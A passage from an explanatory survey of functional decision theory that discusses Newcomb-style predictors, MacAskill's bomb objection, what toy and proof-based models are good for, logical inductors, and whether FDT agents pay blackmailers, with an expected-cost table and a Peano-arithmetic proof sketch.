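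Several commenters accepted that FDT two-boxes against the passport predictor and thought it was right to, since a Scot who two-boxes will still find box B full. Demski suggested an intermediate case in which perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and it shapes how they reason about the boxes. If one of them reasoned differently, the rest of that 10% might too, but this may be too small a change to affect the prediction. MacAskill argues that FDT loses much of its appeal if its answer depends on how the predictor works, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on that. At the least, "FDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem" is true of some versions and false of others.

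MacAskill also finds it implausible that FDT's recommendation should switch abruptly at some point as a predictor gradually becomes more sophisticated. This objection is weaker, because any theory that recommends the option with the highest value will switch abruptly when one option's value overtakes another's, just as a traveller might switch hotels over a tiny change in price.

An intuition-based agent needs only the probability of each prediction given each of its possible outputs, not a yes-or-no answer about who computes its function. Someone still has to justify those probabilities.

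### What toy models are good for

Benja Fallenstein defended toy models in a discussion with a researcher who had used "logical expectations" without fully defining them. Fallenstein said that people could argue about what an agent defined this way would do, but couldn't prove it. In a fully specified model, one can prove exactly what the agent does or write a program that computes it. Writing everything down also exposes hidden assumptions. If a theorem holds only for fair problems and its author forgets to say so, someone else can show that it is false as stated. The other researcher agreed that fully specified models were best.

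Exact rules let a reader correct Slepnev's post on the halting oracle, and let Duclaux and colleagues correct earlier work on programs that read each other's code. But stating an assumption exactly doesn't make it true of any real agent. The modeller also has to settle details that real situations leave open, such as the order in which an agent considers its actions. If changing such a detail changes the result, there is little reason to expect the result to hold for other agents. The cooperation of two FairBots is more likely to carry over, because they still cooperate when the programming language or even the proof system changes.

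A separate argument for applying formal results to practical systems concerns logical inductors. A critic on LessWrong compared decision theories that ignore the computation they require to a vehicle designed without regard to drag. A researcher replied that the aim is to clarify conceptual questions that arise in both abstract and practical settings. The researcher also expected practical systems to fit the definition of a logical inductor closely enough for most of the lessons to apply. This expectation was largely an intuition, which the researcher said one could also get from online learning theory, the study of algorithms that learn from data as it arrives.

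It is hard to say how closely a practical reasoner must resemble a logical inductor before lessons from the theory apply to it, because the definition only constrains the long run. A logical inductor would still be one if its prices on the first million days were replaced with arbitrary numbers, so no finite record can show that a reasoner meets the definition. A lesson is more likely to carry over if the practical reasoner shares the feature the proof relies on.

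Garrabrant's five-and-ten example gives good support for a claim about other agents, since any learner that stops trying an action can get stuck with a low estimate of it. The result about ratifiable policies also gives some support. LIEDT, the evidential agent built on a logical inductor, learns to two-box when the predictor uses the agent's own probability of one-boxing. A value-based learner can't settle on one-boxing in that situation either, even though it uses no market or logic. Diffractor's solution to Troll Bridge gives less support. Its agent crosses because of a limit on how many shares a trader can buy at once, and it isn't clear what would correspond to that limit in a practical reasoner.

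### Judging a formalisation by its answers

Researchers often judge a formalisation by whether it one-boxes, cooperates with a twin or refuses blackmail. According to an argument published in 2026, this is backwards. To say that you should choose an act is only to say that you have decisive reasons for it, so a strong intuition that you should choose it can't be an additional reason.

Such intuitions can still help people discover reasons. The sense that you should cooperate with your twin may come from the thought that your choices are logically guaranteed to match. You can then ask whether this thought is convincing in itself, especially if you reject choosing an act merely because it would be good news, as many people do in the smoking lesion problem. Some supporters of FDT say that you *are* your algorithm, so your twin's choice is also yours. According to the 2026 argument, this claim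 needs support beyond the fact that it leads to cooperation.

A strong intuition might also reflect good reasons that nobody has put into words. The argument is consistent with this, but it implies that whoever relies on the intuition has the burden of proof. That seems reasonable, since people rarely learn whether their verdicts about twins and predictors were correct.

MacAskill's best-known example against FDT relies on a verdict intuition. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. Under FDT, you should take Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", there would almost certainly be no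 bomb.

Demski compares the complaint about this advice to that of a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. Another commenter thinks the example exploits a bias. They argue that most people would refuse to press a button that gave them $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, for reasons unrelated to FDT. The commenter would replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine.

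Each side also gives a reason that can be assessed separately from the example. MacAskill holds that someone who is certain what each option will bring should take the best one. Demski holds that one should judge a choice by its expected result under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent has observed anything. A drawback of MacAskill's principle is that it implies Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay the driver after reaching the city. Demski's principle may suit some agents better than others. One commenter noted that preferences in UDT are over whole histories of the world, with no marker for which person in them is "me". People often care about themselves in particular, so following UDT might be right for an agent without such concerns but wrong for a human.

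If a modeller adjusts a formalisation until it one-boxes, the theorem that it one-boxes is no evidence that one-boxing is rational. A designer who just wants an agent that one-boxes can still make one-boxing a requirement. The five-and-ten problem avoids this difficulty because an agent that wants money and takes the $5 instead of the $10 has failed by its own utility function. We can count that failure against the formalisation without relying on an intuition about which choice is rational.

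### Whether an agent that follows FDT pays blackmailers

One advertised advantage of FDT is that an agent following it does not pay blackmailers. This result comes from a calculation in a particular causal graph and is not a general theorem.

In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer sends a threatening letter to an agent called Fiona only if the blackmailer predicts that she will pay. Paying would prevent the threatened harm, unlike in XOR Blackmail. When Fiona receives the letter, she compares what would happen if her decision function returned "pay" in response to blackmail with what would happen if it returned "refuse". If it returned "refuse", the blackmailer would probably have foreseen this and sent nothing, so she refuses even though the letter has already arrived.

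The answer depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose that she demands $1,000, that carrying out the threat would cost Fiona $1,000,000, and that she always threatens agents who would pay. The expected costs are then:

| Chance that she threatens an agent who would refuse | Cost of refusing | Cost of paying |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | $0 | $1,000 |
| **0.0009** | $900 | $1,000 |
| **0.01** | $10,000 | $1,000 |
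| **1** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

With this kind of blackmailer, FDT recommends refusing only if the error rate is below the demand divided by the damage. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which Fiona still refuses. At 1% she should pay, although a predictor with that error rate is easily accurate enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. FDT also recommends paying someone who threatens everybody.

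Schwarz considers an extremely reliable but not infallible blackmailer who makes a single demand for $1 and threatens you with ruin if you refuse. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. If ruin is a million times worse than losing $1, then under FDT you should also pay unless the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million, and it is hard to imagine a human blackmailer that accurate.

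Schwarz and FDT's supporters still disagree about whether to pay a sufficiently reliable blackmailer. Agents who pay do better among those who receive the letter, but agents who would refuse do better on average across everyone who might have received it. Schwarz accepts both facts but doubts that the average is the right test. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating FDT as a theory of commitment instead of a rival to CDT and EDT. A causal agent would also commit to refusing if it could do so before the blackmailer made her prediction. The disagreement remains for agents who receive the letter without having committed to anything.

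Fiona's reasoning also requires that the blackmailer's prediction depend on Fiona's decision function. If the blackmailer chose her victims by income, refusing would not have prevented the letter, and Fiona should pay according to FDT. A refusal also doesn't show that someone follows FDT. Schwarz points out that an agent who follows causal decision theory will refuse too if it is so proud that it would rather ruin the blackmailer along with itself than pay.

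#### The same claim in a proof-based model

For a simple enough blackmailer, one can prove that a proof-based agent refuses. Let A() be the agent's response to a letter, and suppose the blackmailer runs A() to find out what it is:

```
def U():
    if A() == "pay":      # she foresees payment and sends the letter
        return -1000
    return 0              # she sends nothing
```

Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that paying yields −1,000 and refusing yields 0. If PA is sound, an agent that looks for the best outcome first therefore refuses.

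The result changes if the blackmailer also reasons by proof. Suppose she sends the letter if and only if PA proves that the agent would pay. The agent first checks whether PA proves that refusing leads to no loss, and refuses if so. Otherwise, it checks whether PA proves that paying leads to no loss, and pays if so.

1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the check for refusing would succeed and the agent would refuse. PA can prove this.
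2. If PA proved that the agent pays, it would therefore also prove its own consistency. If PA is consistent, this is impossible, so the blackmailer finds no proof and sends nothing.
3. If PA were inconsistent, the blackmailer would find a proof and send the letter, and the agent would refuse and suffer the loss. PA therefore can't prove that refusing leads to no loss without proving its own consistency, so the check for refusing fails.
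4. PA can prove that *paying* leads to no loss. If the agent pays, PA must be consistent by step 1, and PA can follow step 2 to conclude that no letter is sent.
5. The check for paying succeeds, so the agent's response to a letter is to pay.

This agent would pay if a blackmail letter came. It loses nothing because the blackmailer can't prove that it would pay, and so doesn't send a letter. The agent could respond differently to a letter if it considered paying before refusing.

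#### When the blackmailer follows FDT as well

The blackmailer might also commit to a policy. A LessWrong user imagined an agent that could threaten to destroy the universe unless another agent handed over a cookie. The cookie's owner could resolve always to refuse, and the blackmailer could resolve always to send the threat. The user argued that these resolutions are equivalent, because a promise to refuse is a threat to let the universe end unless the blackmailer backs down. If the same reasoning led both agents to make these commitments, both would lose everything, so it can't be right for such agents to refuse every threat from one another.

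A commenter replied that this argument works only if the two positions are exactly symmetric. If they differ even slightly, one agent's choice no longer logically determines the other's, and the commenter thought the theory then gave no advice. If the commenter is right, neither conclusion follows from the theory as it stands. Slepnev's slides list the effect of "proof warfare" on bargaining and blackmail as further work.

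Updateless choice doesn't guarantee that the two agents will avoid this conflict. According to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, updateless agents with different prior beliefs may adopt very different policies and fail to coordinate. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* finds no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to have decision procedures similar enough for them to settle on fair demands when they bargain. Its author doubts, in particular, that an agent that demands more than its share can infer that its counterpart will do the same. Unless two FDT agents have reason to think their choices are linked in this way, it is only a conjecture that neither would blackmail the other, or that either would refuse to pay.
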